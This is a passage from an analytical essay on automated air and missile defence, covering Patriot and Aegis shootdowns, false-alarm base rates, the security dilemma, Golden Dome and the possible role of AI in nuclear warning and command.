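Designers can also let a system block its operator from firing. After the incidents in Texas, officials tested the Army's AMP-HEL anti-drone laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Colonel Scott McLellan, deputy director of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, told DefenseScoop that the system had prevented operators from firing in several scenarios involving threatening, friendly and unknown aircraft. It once shut itself off because an unrelated airplane was approaching an Albuquerque airport miles away,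 and the testers were confused until they worked out the cause.

The testers also fired the laser for several seconds at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767, at the laser's maximum effective range, and defence officials reported that the laser did no damage to civilian airplanes. In April, the FAA (2026) concluded that, with proper safety controls, the system did not pose "undue risk to passenger aircraft". The Pentagon promised to keep coordinating the laser's use with the agency.

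This is a fairly good example of safeguards lowering the risk from a weapon, although the public has to rely largely on the agencies' own account. A task force spokesperson declined to give DefenseScoop a copy of the agreement. The conclusion also covers passenger aircraft, which broadcast their positions. It applies much less to small government drones like the one soldiers shot down.

### Adversaries who adapt

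Bad weather may confuse a detector, but an adversary deliberately looks for the detector's weaknesses. As a result, a system that worked well in its first month may do worse in its sixth, even if nobody has moved it.

Axelsson expected attackers to target intrusion detectors more often as the detectors became common. The paper also repeats advice from physical security that the best time to get past a burglar alarm is during the working day, when staff are used to false alarms. An intruder who does this exploits the base rate and doesn't need to know how the alarm is wired.

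Adversaries can also change the base rate on purpose. Suppose they release 90 cheap decoys near the quiet base and half of them set off the alarm. With these 45 extra false alarms, only about 10% of the detector's alarms are real, and the guards have almost twice as many to check. If the base responds by making the detector less sensitive, more of the 10 real threats will get through. Axelsson points out this link between detection and false-alarm rates. At the extremes, a detector could catch every threat by flagging everything or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing.

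An enemy may also avoid the system. *Lasers down 11 cartel drones along southern border, US military says* (Reuters, 2026) cites US Northern Command's count of 11 drones that lasers shot down in about a week on the Mexican border. Ryan (2026), in *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%*, reports the Army's claim of a much larger effect on drone traffic. Such a drop would be expected if smugglers gave up, but also if they flew somewhere else or waited for rain, which weakens a laser beam. A few months of figures from neighbouring stretches of border would help to separate these explanations.

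### The risk of leaving a system out

A calculation that counts only the harm a defensive system does will always favour switching it off. In *Managing Inherent Risk*, Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026) propose a fuller account. They are engineers at the Technical University of Braunschweig, and they apply ideas from car safety to weapons that defend civilian areas. Their paper covers defence systems in general, not AI in particular, and it provides categories without measuring the risks.

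Risk can be divided into three parts. Unintended harm includes damage from interception debris or from a missile that launches without a command. Intended harm is damage to a threatening object, such as destroying an incoming drone. Harm from external threats includes the damage the drone would do if nobody stopped it.

Civilian safety engineers usually try to reduce every kind of harm, but an air-defence battery must be able to cause some harm to be useful. Braun and colleagues therefore leave intended harm to military decisions and the law of armed conflict. They want engineers to reduce unintended harm much as they would in a car, and to weigh any that remains against the external threat.

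One example compares the risks of deploying an air-defence battery with the risks of not deploying it. A deployed battery may drop debris on people or property, come under attack itself and affect whether the conflict escalates, but it can also destroy the incoming target and reduces the threat from the air. An undeployed battery drops no debris and draws no fire to the area, but the threat from the air remains in full, and accidents can still happen while crews store, transport or maintain the battery.

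The drone that soldiers shot down near Fort Hancock is hard to classify under this scheme. The soldiers meant to hit it, so in ordinary language the harm was intended. But Braun and colleagues define intended harm as harm to an object that poses a threat, and this drone posed none. The loss therefore seems to count as unintended harm, even though the laser did what its operators wanted. That is probably the right classification, because otherwise a military could exclude its worst misidentifications from safety management by arguing that the shots were deliberate.

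Braun and colleagues also contrast peacetime with wartime. If a battery's missile engine ignites by accident and the missile hits a civilian building, they suspect the public would barely tolerate it in peacetime, but might accept it much more readily if people believed an attack was coming. The damage is the same in both cases, but the battery protects people from a much greater threat in wartime. Since a defence system can take decades to develop, its designers may be choosing safety features for a political situation that will have changed by the time it enters service.

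The estimate of the threat is the weakest part of the balance. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this risk is "extremely hard to calculate", because defenders see only part of what an adversary has and must predict what it will do.

Suppose a battery near a city causes an average of 0.5 accidental deaths a year and would save 40 lives if an attack came. It saves more lives than it takes if the chance of an attack in a given year is above 0.5/40, or 1.25%. If the chance is 10%, the battery saves an average of four lives a year, eight times as many as it takes. If the chance is 0.1%, it saves an average of 0.04, far fewer than it takes. Two honest intelligence officers could easily give estimates that far apart. The battery may also change the chance of an attack by deterring or provoking one.

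Even when a system's benefits outweigh its damage overall, the damage may be distributed unfairly. Braun and colleagues cite a warning by Koopman and Widen, who write about automated vehicles, that a system with a good overall record may still behave unacceptably under specific conditions. They say their method avoids this problem because it weighs benefit and damage within the same scenario. But even within one scenario, the benefit and damage can fall on different people. When a battery intercepts a missile aimed at a ministry, debris may land on a family several streets away who were in no danger until the battery fired.

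The balance does at least show what is lost by withholding a system. In Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. In the illustrative example, switching off the detector at the besieged base would prevent a tenth of a false alarm and leave 990 threats unannounced. At the quiet base, it would prevent 40 false alarms and leave about 10 threats unannounced. That is a poor trade if the detector only sounds a siren, but it may be a good one if the detector fires a gun.

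## What happened when automated air defences met conditions they were not designed for?

Armed forces have used computers for decades to help decide when to shoot at aircraft and missiles. The best-documented cases involve Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence battery, and Aegis, which combines the radar, computers and missiles that protect US Navy ships. In the shootdowns of 1988 and 2003, these systems classified objects mostly by applying rules that engineers had written about speed, height, course and radio replies, and did not rely on machine learning.

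The air defence systems in these cases followed written rules, which limits what the cases can show about AI. Engineers can read a rule and work out which objects will fool it, but this is much harder with a model that has learned from examples. Error rates don't transfer either, because an image model makes different mistakes from a 1980s radar computer. But the crew's job is much the same, because someone still has to notice within seconds or minutes when a usually reliable machine is wrong.

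John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that newer automation will repeat Patriot's problems. He calls the system's rules "brittle", meaning that they couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Learned models often have the same weakness.

### From Safeguard to Patriot

Patriot's automatic mode originated in preparations for nuclear war. In the 1970s, the United States briefly deployed Safeguard, its first working defence against ballistic missiles, to destroy incoming warheads at the edge of space. Once people authorised it to start, the computer ran most of the battle. Hawley considers that a reasonable design, because a country under nuclear attack will accept very high risks.

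One of the contractor's engineers told him that Patriot's automatic mode used engagement logic (the rules for choosing what to shoot and when) adapted from Safeguard. But the Army fielded Patriot in 1984 to shoot down aircraft, in lower and more cluttered airspace where friendly objects are much easier to mistake for hostile ones.

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with an operator in the loop, and an automatic mode, with an operator on the loop. In automatic mode, operators had few ways to influence an engagement other than halting it.

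Some Army officials wanted automatic mode to be the normal way of fighting. Early studies that Hawley worked on helped make the case against using it for aircraft, and the first guidance to units was not to use it. The Army kept the mode anyway because Safeguard's logic was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. The system could therefore fire by itself from the start, and only the written guidance kept crews from using automatic mode.

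That instruction became harder to follow from 1988, when upgrades began to give Patriot a limited ability to stop short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to approve each step. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode and fired at Iraqi Scud missiles. Analysts have disputed how many they hit, but the Army came out of the war very confident in the system. Anecdotal reports also described near misses with friendly aircraft, but they can't establish how common these were.

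In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, Hawley (2007) reports that operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying objects. Software updates didn't fully fix the problem, and training didn't warn operators about it. Developers assumed that crews would compensate for the errors, but nobody tested whether they could. Hawley also reports that the Army moved to less experienced crews and gave them less training.

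Army guidance from 2002 reversed the earlier official advice by making automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Hawley says he warned against this course in a 1992 paper, and that a member of the Army's investigating team later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. The 1992 version was unpublished, and the Army Research Laboratory didn't publish a version until 2005, after the shootdowns, so outsiders can't easily check how specific the original warning was.

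### The shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot system was used to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board notes that it had no general role against aircraft. But it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, one in self-defence and one while defending against ballistic missiles, killing three aircrew.

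In the self-defence case, the system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile. The crew had less than 10 seconds to decide whether to fire, and the rules of engagement allowed them to.

Commanders apparently wanted a second look before any further launch, so they ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until a launcher was ready. Hawley describes how this precaution led to the loss of a US Navy F/A-18:

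1. Radio interference caused the radar system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who was in charge of several batteries, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted them to prepare.
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The director either didn't know this or forgot it.
4. As soon as a launcher was ready, nothing held the computer back, and the first available launcher fired.
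5. The interceptor approached the place where the missile should have been and switched on its own seeker, which found the F/A-18.

The standby order had cut the computer's working connection to a launcher but left its permission to fire in place, so restoring the connection had the same effect as an order to shoot. Switching the batteries to semi-automatic mode would have kept a separate human approval step, but that step might have taken too much time against a real missile.

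On this account, better identification equipment on the F/A-18 might not have saved it, because the computer was firing at a nonexistent missile and the jet happened to be nearby. In a 2007 review, Hawley says only that the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile, which suggests a different problem and remedy.

The two shootdowns may also have involved different levels of human control. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. They presumably mean the Tornado, since the batteries that fired on the F/A-18 were in automatic mode. If so, Patriot shot down the Tornado with a human in the loop and the F/A-18 with a human on the loop.

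An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it judged there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. Human supervision offered a real chance to save the pilot if the board was right, but little chance in practice if Hawley was.

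### How much was the automation to blame?

American Patriot units fired at 11 targets in the campaign, nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. Hawley reports this as a fratricide rate of 18%, which the Army general who commissioned the laboratory's inquiry considered unacceptable.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. This figure measures the risk to an aircraft on a single flight, while the 18% is the share of Patriot's shots that were mistakes. The two differ so much because real threats were so rare. The Defense Science Board estimated that, with about 60 Patriot units deployed, there were millions of possible encounters with friendly aircraft, enough for even a very unlikely failure to occur.

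The 18% figure is also based on only 11 engagements. If these were independent and equally risky, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 2% to 52%, which is too wide for 18% to be a reliable prediction for the next war.

The Defense Science Board blamed Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly jets. It also found serious failures elsewhere, including in identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded radio signal to an aircraft and waits for its transponder to reply. Mode IV, the military version in use, "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

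Communications were also poor. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis ships couldn't reliably match each other's tracks (running records of an object's movement). Some batteries even had a weak connection to their own battalion headquarters. An operator who doubted the computer would have had little else to consult, so telling operators to be more sceptical could have had only a limited effect.

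In a third friendly-fire incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, an error that automatic firing can't explain.

The public evidence doesn't show how much each cause contributed. The full report is classified, and according to its public summary, there is often too little data to establish exactly what failed. A case report like this can prove that a kind of accident is possible and trace the events that led to it, but it can't show how often such accidents happen and can rarely prove that fixing one fault would have prevented them.

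Later tests make bad luck a less likely explanation for the shootdowns. Around 2006, the Army tested new Patriot software meant to fix many of the problems. Hawley reports that fratricides, and the conditions that led to them in Iraq, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. The crews were inadequately trained, though, so the results couldn't separate faults in the software from faults in how they used it. In 2017, Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

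### Iran Air Flight 655

Aegis was involved in a different kind of failure on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The system's recordings were largely correct, but the crew's reports were not. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used the ship's tapes to reconstruct what happened.

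Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of a possible attack that weekend. The flight was 27 minutes late, which made it harder to match with a timetable. The captain decided to fire only about seven minutes after the first radar contact.

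| | Aegis recordings | Crew's reports or recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing steadily to about 13,500 feet | Descending; several people remembered about 7,800 feet |
| Speed near the end | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Transponder reply | Mode III, which civilian aircraft use | Also Mode II, which is military |
| Aircraft type | Not something Aegis could determine | F-14 |

The military reply probably came from another aircraft. The operator had set a separate IFF device to send queries to the area around the airport, and its range setting didn't automatically follow a moving aircraft. Investigators thought the device might have picked up a military plane on the ground. The reply matched a code that Iranian F-14s were using, and the operator announced an F-14. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and Captain William Rogers acknowledged this by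 raising his hand, but no one else disputed the identification.

The reports that the airliner was descending are harder to explain. Vincennes had first given the airliner track number 4474, while the nearby frigate USS Sides was reporting it as 4131. The computers correctly merged the two records under 4131. About three minutes later, 4474 reappeared on the shared data network, assigned to a friendly jet more than 100 miles away.

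In *The Fog of War* (2018), Samuel Cox, then director of the Navy's history office, blames this change. He writes that Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the friendly jet but not of the airliner. In his short account, written 30 years later, Cox doesn't say which record of the exchange he relies on.

The tapes give this explanation some support. In the Department of Defense timeline, an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, one or two minutes before the captain fired. The track's speed was 448 knots, close to the speed two crew members later remembered for the airliner.

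The senior officers who reviewed the investigation didn't mention the reused number. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought stress was the most likely cause. Medical experts had suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misread evidence as confirming it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that investigators could not reconcile the reports with the recordings. The explanations are compatible, because a reading from the wrong aircraft could have started the error and the expectation of an attack could have kept people from questioning it.

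Some of the crew could easily have checked the aircraft's height. The large screens in front of the captain couldn't show height in real time, but individual consoles could. The captain's main adviser on air threats had a console directly in front of him but relied on his colleagues. He later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

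Knowing the correct altitude might not have saved the airliner. Crist thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably wasn't decisive, because a hostile aircraft at the airliner's actual altitude could still have attacked, and the airliner hadn't answered any warnings.

### A system for the ocean in a crowded gulf

Much of the value of Aegis comes from its long-range radar, which gives a crew time to gather information. Vincennes lost most of that time because the airliner took off only 47 nautical miles away. At five or six miles a minute, an aircraft detected 200 miles out would have taken more than half an hour to arrive.

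The Gulf also made identification harder. Air corridors covered more than half of it, so an aircraft's presence in one was weak evidence that it was not hostile. Local directives required crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner was a suspected enemy before anyone had evidence about it in particular. Crist later ordered the directives corrected.

Crowe wrote that the loss of time near a land airfield was "not the fault of the system but geography", though commanders had chosen to send the ship there. According to Cox, this was the first time that one of the Navy's newest Aegis cruisers had operated in such confined waters, and the head of the Navy had objected. Crowe supported the deployment, and his argument was a serious one. Iran had shore-based Silkworm missiles that could reach a ship within seconds, and he considered Aegis the best defence against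 them.

David Carlson, the captain of a less advanced ship, Sides, judged the same aircraft more accurately. Cox writes that Carlson saw it climbing without any of a fighter's electronic emissions and concluded that it was an airliner, but didn't pass on his assessment because he assumed that Vincennes had a better picture. The 1988 investigation recorded only that Carlson judged the aircraft to be no threat. If Cox's account is right, confidence in Aegis kept the Vincennes crew from receiving a correction from another ship.

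### Army and Navy practice

Kahn and colleagues use these cases to compare two approaches to automation. Patriot and Aegis can both be set to leave identification to people, recommend targets, or fire automatically at objects that meet set criteria unless somebody intervenes. The Army made automatic engagement its default and trained Patriot crews largely through repeated drills. The Navy involves several trained sailors in identifying a track, even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode, and relies more on their judgement.

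On this reading, Army crews accepted false information from a machine, while a Navy crew failed to use correct information from one. The comparison is less clear-cut than it looks, but it does show that two services can operate similar equipment very differently, and that giving people more control over decisions doesn't prevent disasters.

Aegis recorded a climbing object with a civilian transponder code, and people had to work out what it was. Crowe's endorsement contradicts Kahn and colleagues' statement that Aegis identified the airliner as civilian, because the Navy had never claimed that the system could identify an aircraft's type. The crew accepted one misleading IFF reading and overlooked many accurate altitude readings, so they did not simply distrust machines.

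Some of the evidence about Navy practice comes from a 1991 training manual, which may partly reflect lessons from the Vincennes disaster three years earlier. The manual warns that IFF equipment can fail, but adds that if time is short and no correct reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that follows this advice may distrust its equipment and still be quick to fire.

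The time available to decide also differed. Patriot's crew had less than 10 seconds to decide about the Tornado, while Rogers learned of the airliner about four minutes before he fired. A service whose crews usually have minutes can involve more people in the decision to fire.

In a more recent Navy case, on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier USS Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. Navy investigators, whose report was published in December 2025, concluded that the captain had been wrong to fire. They also criticised the ship's lack of training with the rest of the carrier group and the crew's failure to challenge the decision forcefully enough.

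This case suggests that human judgement does not reliably prevent fratricide. A captain made the decision and the aircraft came from the ship's own carrier group, yet the Navy crew made the same kind of mistake that Patriot crews had made in 2003. This doesn't prove that the Army's approach is just as safe. A fair comparison would require data on how often each service met friendly aircraft in similar conditions and correctly held its fire, and accident investigations seldom count those encounters.

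### The cost of holding fire

After Patriot destroyed the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from an Air Force controller. Getting approval would often take too long against a ballistic missile, and Hawley writes that the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot caused no more fratricides in the campaign, but it also made no more launches, and luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to stop. The outcome is therefore little evidence of whether the restriction made coalition forces safer. Similar limits were still in place in 2017.

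The rules that governed Vincennes were partly a response to another ship's earlier failure to defend itself. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark, which did not fire in its own defence, and 37 sailors died. According to Crowe's endorsement in the Department of Defense report, commanders then received revised rules stressing that they didn't have to be shot at before responding. Vincennes fired on the airliner less than 14 months after the attack on Stark. The revised rules encouraged captains to act before they were certain, though they weren't the only cause.

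Changing the rules for firing does not help against a threat that goes undetected. In 2026, a drone that reportedly went undetected killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. If no sensor picked it up, neither automatic fire nor a more careful operator could have stopped it.

Hawley criticises Patriot but wants to keep automatic engagement, because people who insist on approving every step may be overwhelmed when many missiles arrive at once. He wants crews to work through difficult cases so that they learn when they can trust the system and when they should check it. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and began teaching operators to question the computer's classifications. But by 2017 it had not made the training substantially longer, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became fully proficient.

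## Does a defensive purpose make a system safer?

Air-defence accidents happen when people or machines misinterpret what they detect. A defence that works as intended can also be dangerous, because other states may respond to it in ways that make war more likely.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure, a problem known as the security dilemma. A homeowner can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone else, but states often have no equivalent. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. Germany had reason to worry even if Britain's leaders wanted peace, because they couldn't bind their successors.

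Jervis thought the severity of the dilemma depended on two variables. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage. If a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces with less than a dollar of defences, neither has much reason to start an arms race. If whoever strikes first will probably win, even a peaceful state may feel it has to attack in a crisis.

The other variable is whether anyone can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. A fort is fairly easy to classify because it can't move into enemy territory. Anti-aircraft missiles are harder to classify. Their crews have to wait for aircraft to come to them, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield. Combining the two variables gives four situations.

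| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Forces look alike | Arms races and pressure to strike first | Some mutual fear, but states can often feel safe together |
| Forces look different | Aggression is possible, but preparations give warning | States can protect themselves without threatening others |

Europe in 1914 came close to the top-left situation, largely because its leaders believed the offence had the advantage. Trenches and machine guns soon proved them wrong. A state's behaviour depends on what its leaders think a weapon can do, which may differ from what it can actually do.

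### When protecting cities looks like a threat

Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of offensive and defensive. In 1978 Jervis took it as generally agreed that no state could defend itself against a large nuclear attack. States relied instead on "second-strike" capability, the ability to retaliate after an attack. While both sides have this capability, neither gains by attacking first. A state that could protect its cities would no longer have to fear retaliation and could threaten others more freely. For this reason, some arms-control experts opposed interceptors around cities but accepted them around missile silos, where they protected the means of retaliation.

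Suppose a state has 300 nuclear warheads, and a surprise attack by its rival would destroy 90% of them. The rival then builds a defence that can stop 30 warheads. If the state fires them all first, 270 warheads still arrive, so the defence barely matters. If the rival strikes first, only 30 warheads survive to retaliate, and the defence can stop all of them.

Let N be the number of warheads, s the share that a first strike destroys and D the number that the defence can stop. The number of warheads that arrive in retaliation is:

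N × (1 − s) − D

If the result is negative, none arrive. Here, 300 × 0.1 − 30 = 0.

This idealised case assumes that every interceptor destroys a warhead rather than a decoy, that the state waits for the first strike to land before it fires, and that it has no other way to retaliate. The rival's leaders would have to be confident of all three assumptions before they attacked.

Real interceptors sometimes miss. If each of the 30 had a 90% chance of stopping its warhead, an average of three warheads would get through, and the chance of stopping all 30 would be only about 4%. The rival would need interceptors that worked 97.7% of the time just to have an even chance of escaping retaliation completely, and few leaders would start a nuclear war on those odds.

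Unreliable interceptors are more useful against small attacks, because a defender can fire several at each warhead. The table is for 30 interceptors divided evenly among the warheads, assuming they miss independently of one another.

| Attack | Warheads fired | Arrive if interceptors always work | Arrive on average if each shot has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental launch | 1 | 0 | Almost 0 |
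| Attack by a small nuclear state | 10 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Retaliation after a first strike | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Full attack | 300 | 270 | 285 |

This is a strong argument for limited defences. Even poor interceptors would save many lives in an accident or a small attack, and retaliation would still be devastating. Assuming that interceptors fail independently overstates their effectiveness, though, because a decoy that fools one may fool them all.

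A defence can also deter. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two ways to discourage an attacker: show that the attack will probably fail, or threaten unacceptable consequences. Strategists call these denial and punishment. Suppose a rival considers firing one warhead at a remote base to frighten the other side into backing down. If 30 good interceptors protect the base, the rival would have to fire dozens of warheads to be confident of a hit, and an attack that size would no longer look limited.

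But the state with 300 warheads can't easily check how well its rival's interceptors work, so it may plan for the worst. It could build another 300 warheads, so that 60 survive a first strike and 30 arrive even if every interceptor hits. It could get the same result without new warheads by hiding or protecting its existing ones better, so that it loses 80% instead of 90%. Or it could plan to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack, before the rival's warheads land. The last option may need no new missiles, but it makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

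### Golden Dome

The United States is now having this argument about Golden Dome, its planned national missile defence. According to the Congressional Research Service, earlier policy was to defend against "rogue states" and against accidental or unauthorised launches, while relying on nuclear weapons to deter Russia and China. In January 2025, President Trump promised in an executive order to defend the country against any foreign aerial attack. A defence that could stop a full Russian or Chinese attack could more easily stop what was left of either arsenal after an American first strike.

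Russia and China made this objection in a May 2025 joint statement that accused Washington of seeking a "first strike" capability (Liang, 2025, *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique*). CSIS's *Golden Dome for America* describes a Chinese arms-control scholar's concern about "left-of-launch" capabilities, which stop missiles before they take off. In April 2026, The Washington Times reported that officials had told senators that Golden Dome would use cyberattacks as well as interceptors. If those attacks could disable missiles on the ground, they would be just as useful in a first strike.

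The programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, described a narrower goal in September 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the first stage, due by 2028, will connect existing systems to defend against rogue states and "decapitation", a surprise attack on a country's leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, will add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

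Defending leaders against a decapitation strike is like defending missile silos, because it preserves the ability to retaliate. Under Jervis's scheme, it should worry a rival less than a shield over cities. Defending against a rogue state requires covering cities but may need few interceptors. However, Russia and China also have to prepare for the second stage and for whoever is president by then.

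How much a missile defence threatens a rival also depends on the size of the rival's arsenal. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each until it expired in February 2026. A state with that many would still have 155 after losing 90% of them, and a defence that could reliably stop 30 warheads would stop only about a fifth of those. Golden Dome should therefore start to worry a state with a small arsenal much sooner.

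Supporters think these fears are exaggerated. CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* presents the programme as a continuation of decades of American work and points out that Russia and China have been building their own defences. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* (2026) justifies it partly by the threat of coercive or limited nuclear attacks, against which denial is most likely to work.

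The Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations* calls the project "expensive, ineffective, and destabilizing". A defence can be both ineffective and destabilising if it would fail against a full attack but a rival fears it could stop a retaliation weakened by a first strike. However, the more certain critics are that the interceptors won't work, the weaker their case that anyone would trust the system enough to strike first.

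The historical evidence is mixed. The Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025) recounts that Washington and Moscow agreed in a 1972 treaty to limit missile defences, partly to reduce the incentive to build more missiles. When the United States left the treaty in 2002, the two countries still agreed to cut their nuclear forces. In 2018, President Putin announced new nuclear weapons designed to get past American defences, though Russia might have built some of them anyway.

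By late November 2026, most of the contested technology was still years away. Twelve companies had passed the first ground tests for space-based interceptors. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* lists the first flight tests for 2027, a final test against a missile in flight for 2029, and purchases for 2030 at the earliest. Guetlein had also reported two successful tests of sensors, communications and weapons working together, but the details are classified, according to AMAC's *Golden Dome Missile Shield Passes First Tests, Targets 2028 Launch*.

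Funding for Golden Dome was also uncertain. A Senate committee proposed $9.4 billion for fiscal year 2027, about $8.1 billion less than the administration wanted, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Congress had not passed the bill. The programme's deputy director said work was continuing with money from the previous year, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

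Guetlein puts Golden Dome's cost at $185 billion through 2035, while the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that fully carried out Trump's order. The two figures describe different systems. Defense Daily's *Fischer Says Golden Dome Boosters Need To Increase Capitol Hill Support* explains that the Pentagon declined to brief the CBO on what it planned to build. This secrecy also makes it hard to reassure Russia and China that the defence will stay small.

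Officials have said little about AI's role in Golden Dome. Edwards (2026), in *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*, quotes Guetlein's promise of a shield that is "layered, integrated, and automated", and the Pentagon's research chief named AI among the technologies the shield would use. AI's likely tasks include combining data from many sensors, matching interceptors to targets and telling warheads from debris and decoys.

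An AI model that identified warheads more accurately would help defend against both a North Korean attack and a weakened Russian retaliation, and its developers couldn't improve one defence without improving the other. They would also have to train it mostly on tests and simulations, while adversaries designed decoys to fool it. The lighter US review for some local-defence weapons depends on how operators use them, so it doesn't help predict how a nuclear rival would respond.

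### AI in nuclear warning and command

Some of the radars and satellites that guide interceptors also warn leaders of a nuclear attack. Suppose an AI model mistakes a rocket carrying a weather satellite for a missile. If its output goes only to an interceptor battery, the error may waste an interceptor. If it also goes to the president's advisers, they may have minutes to decide whether to recommend nuclear retaliation.

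Shanahan (2025), a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, describes five functions of American nuclear command in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. They are managing the forces, carrying out orders, monitoring, planning and decision-making. AI raises different problems in each of the last three.

Monitoring means collecting and assessing information about forces, possible targets and world events. AI could improve it by detecting launches sooner or by ruling out harmless ones. But real attacks almost never happen, so false alarms are a serious worry. A model that examined 1,000 suspicious events a year and wrongly reported an attack in one out of 10,000 would give a false warning about once a decade. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles that did not exist. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov,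 judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles.

Planning means preparing options for using nuclear weapons. Staff can do much of this in peacetime, so they have time to check an AI model's work. A model could still leave out an option or rely on an outdated assumption, and the mistake might go unnoticed until a crisis, when a leader has to choose among the options.

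Political promises mostly address decision-making. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement isn't binding, and a president could honour it while relying entirely on AI-generated warnings and options.

Shanahan worries most about AI influencing nuclear planning indirectly. An image model might label a vehicle in an ordinary intelligence report, a language model might summarise the report, and a nuclear planner might read the summary without knowing that AI was involved. Shanahan wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

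It is unclear how close governments are to this. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Yet in March 2025 the head of US Strategic Command had told senators that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", under human authority. Fujimoto and Benz add that the Pentagon's plan to connect its command networks relies on AI to analyse information and aims to include nuclear command. A strict separation between AI and nuclear command therefore looks hard to maintain, although these statements don't show that AI already shapes nuclear decisions.

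AI that tracks an opponent's weapons could be more destabilising than AI that watches for attacks. Suppose the state with 300 warheads in the earlier example hides half of them on submarines that its rival can't find. If a first strike destroys the other half, 150 survive, and 120 get past the rival's defence. If better tracking lets the rival destroy 90% of the total, only 30 survive, and none get through, even though the rival has added no interceptors.

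A country might build a submarine-tracking system to protect its cargo ships, but the same system could threaten a rival's missile submarines. Jervis noticed this overlap in the 1970s, when American officials wanted anti-submarine forces to keep Atlantic supply routes open in a long war. He thought a navy could design forces for that mission without endangering Soviet missile submarines, but that doing so would be difficult. Software that finds submarines anywhere in an ocean would make it even harder.

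### Finding a flaw to repair it or exploit it

Offence and defence are even harder to tell apart in work on software vulnerabilities. A team that wants to repair a program and a team that wants to break into it both start by studying how it works, looking for a flaw, checking that the flaw is real and working out what someone could do with it. AI can speed up each of these steps.

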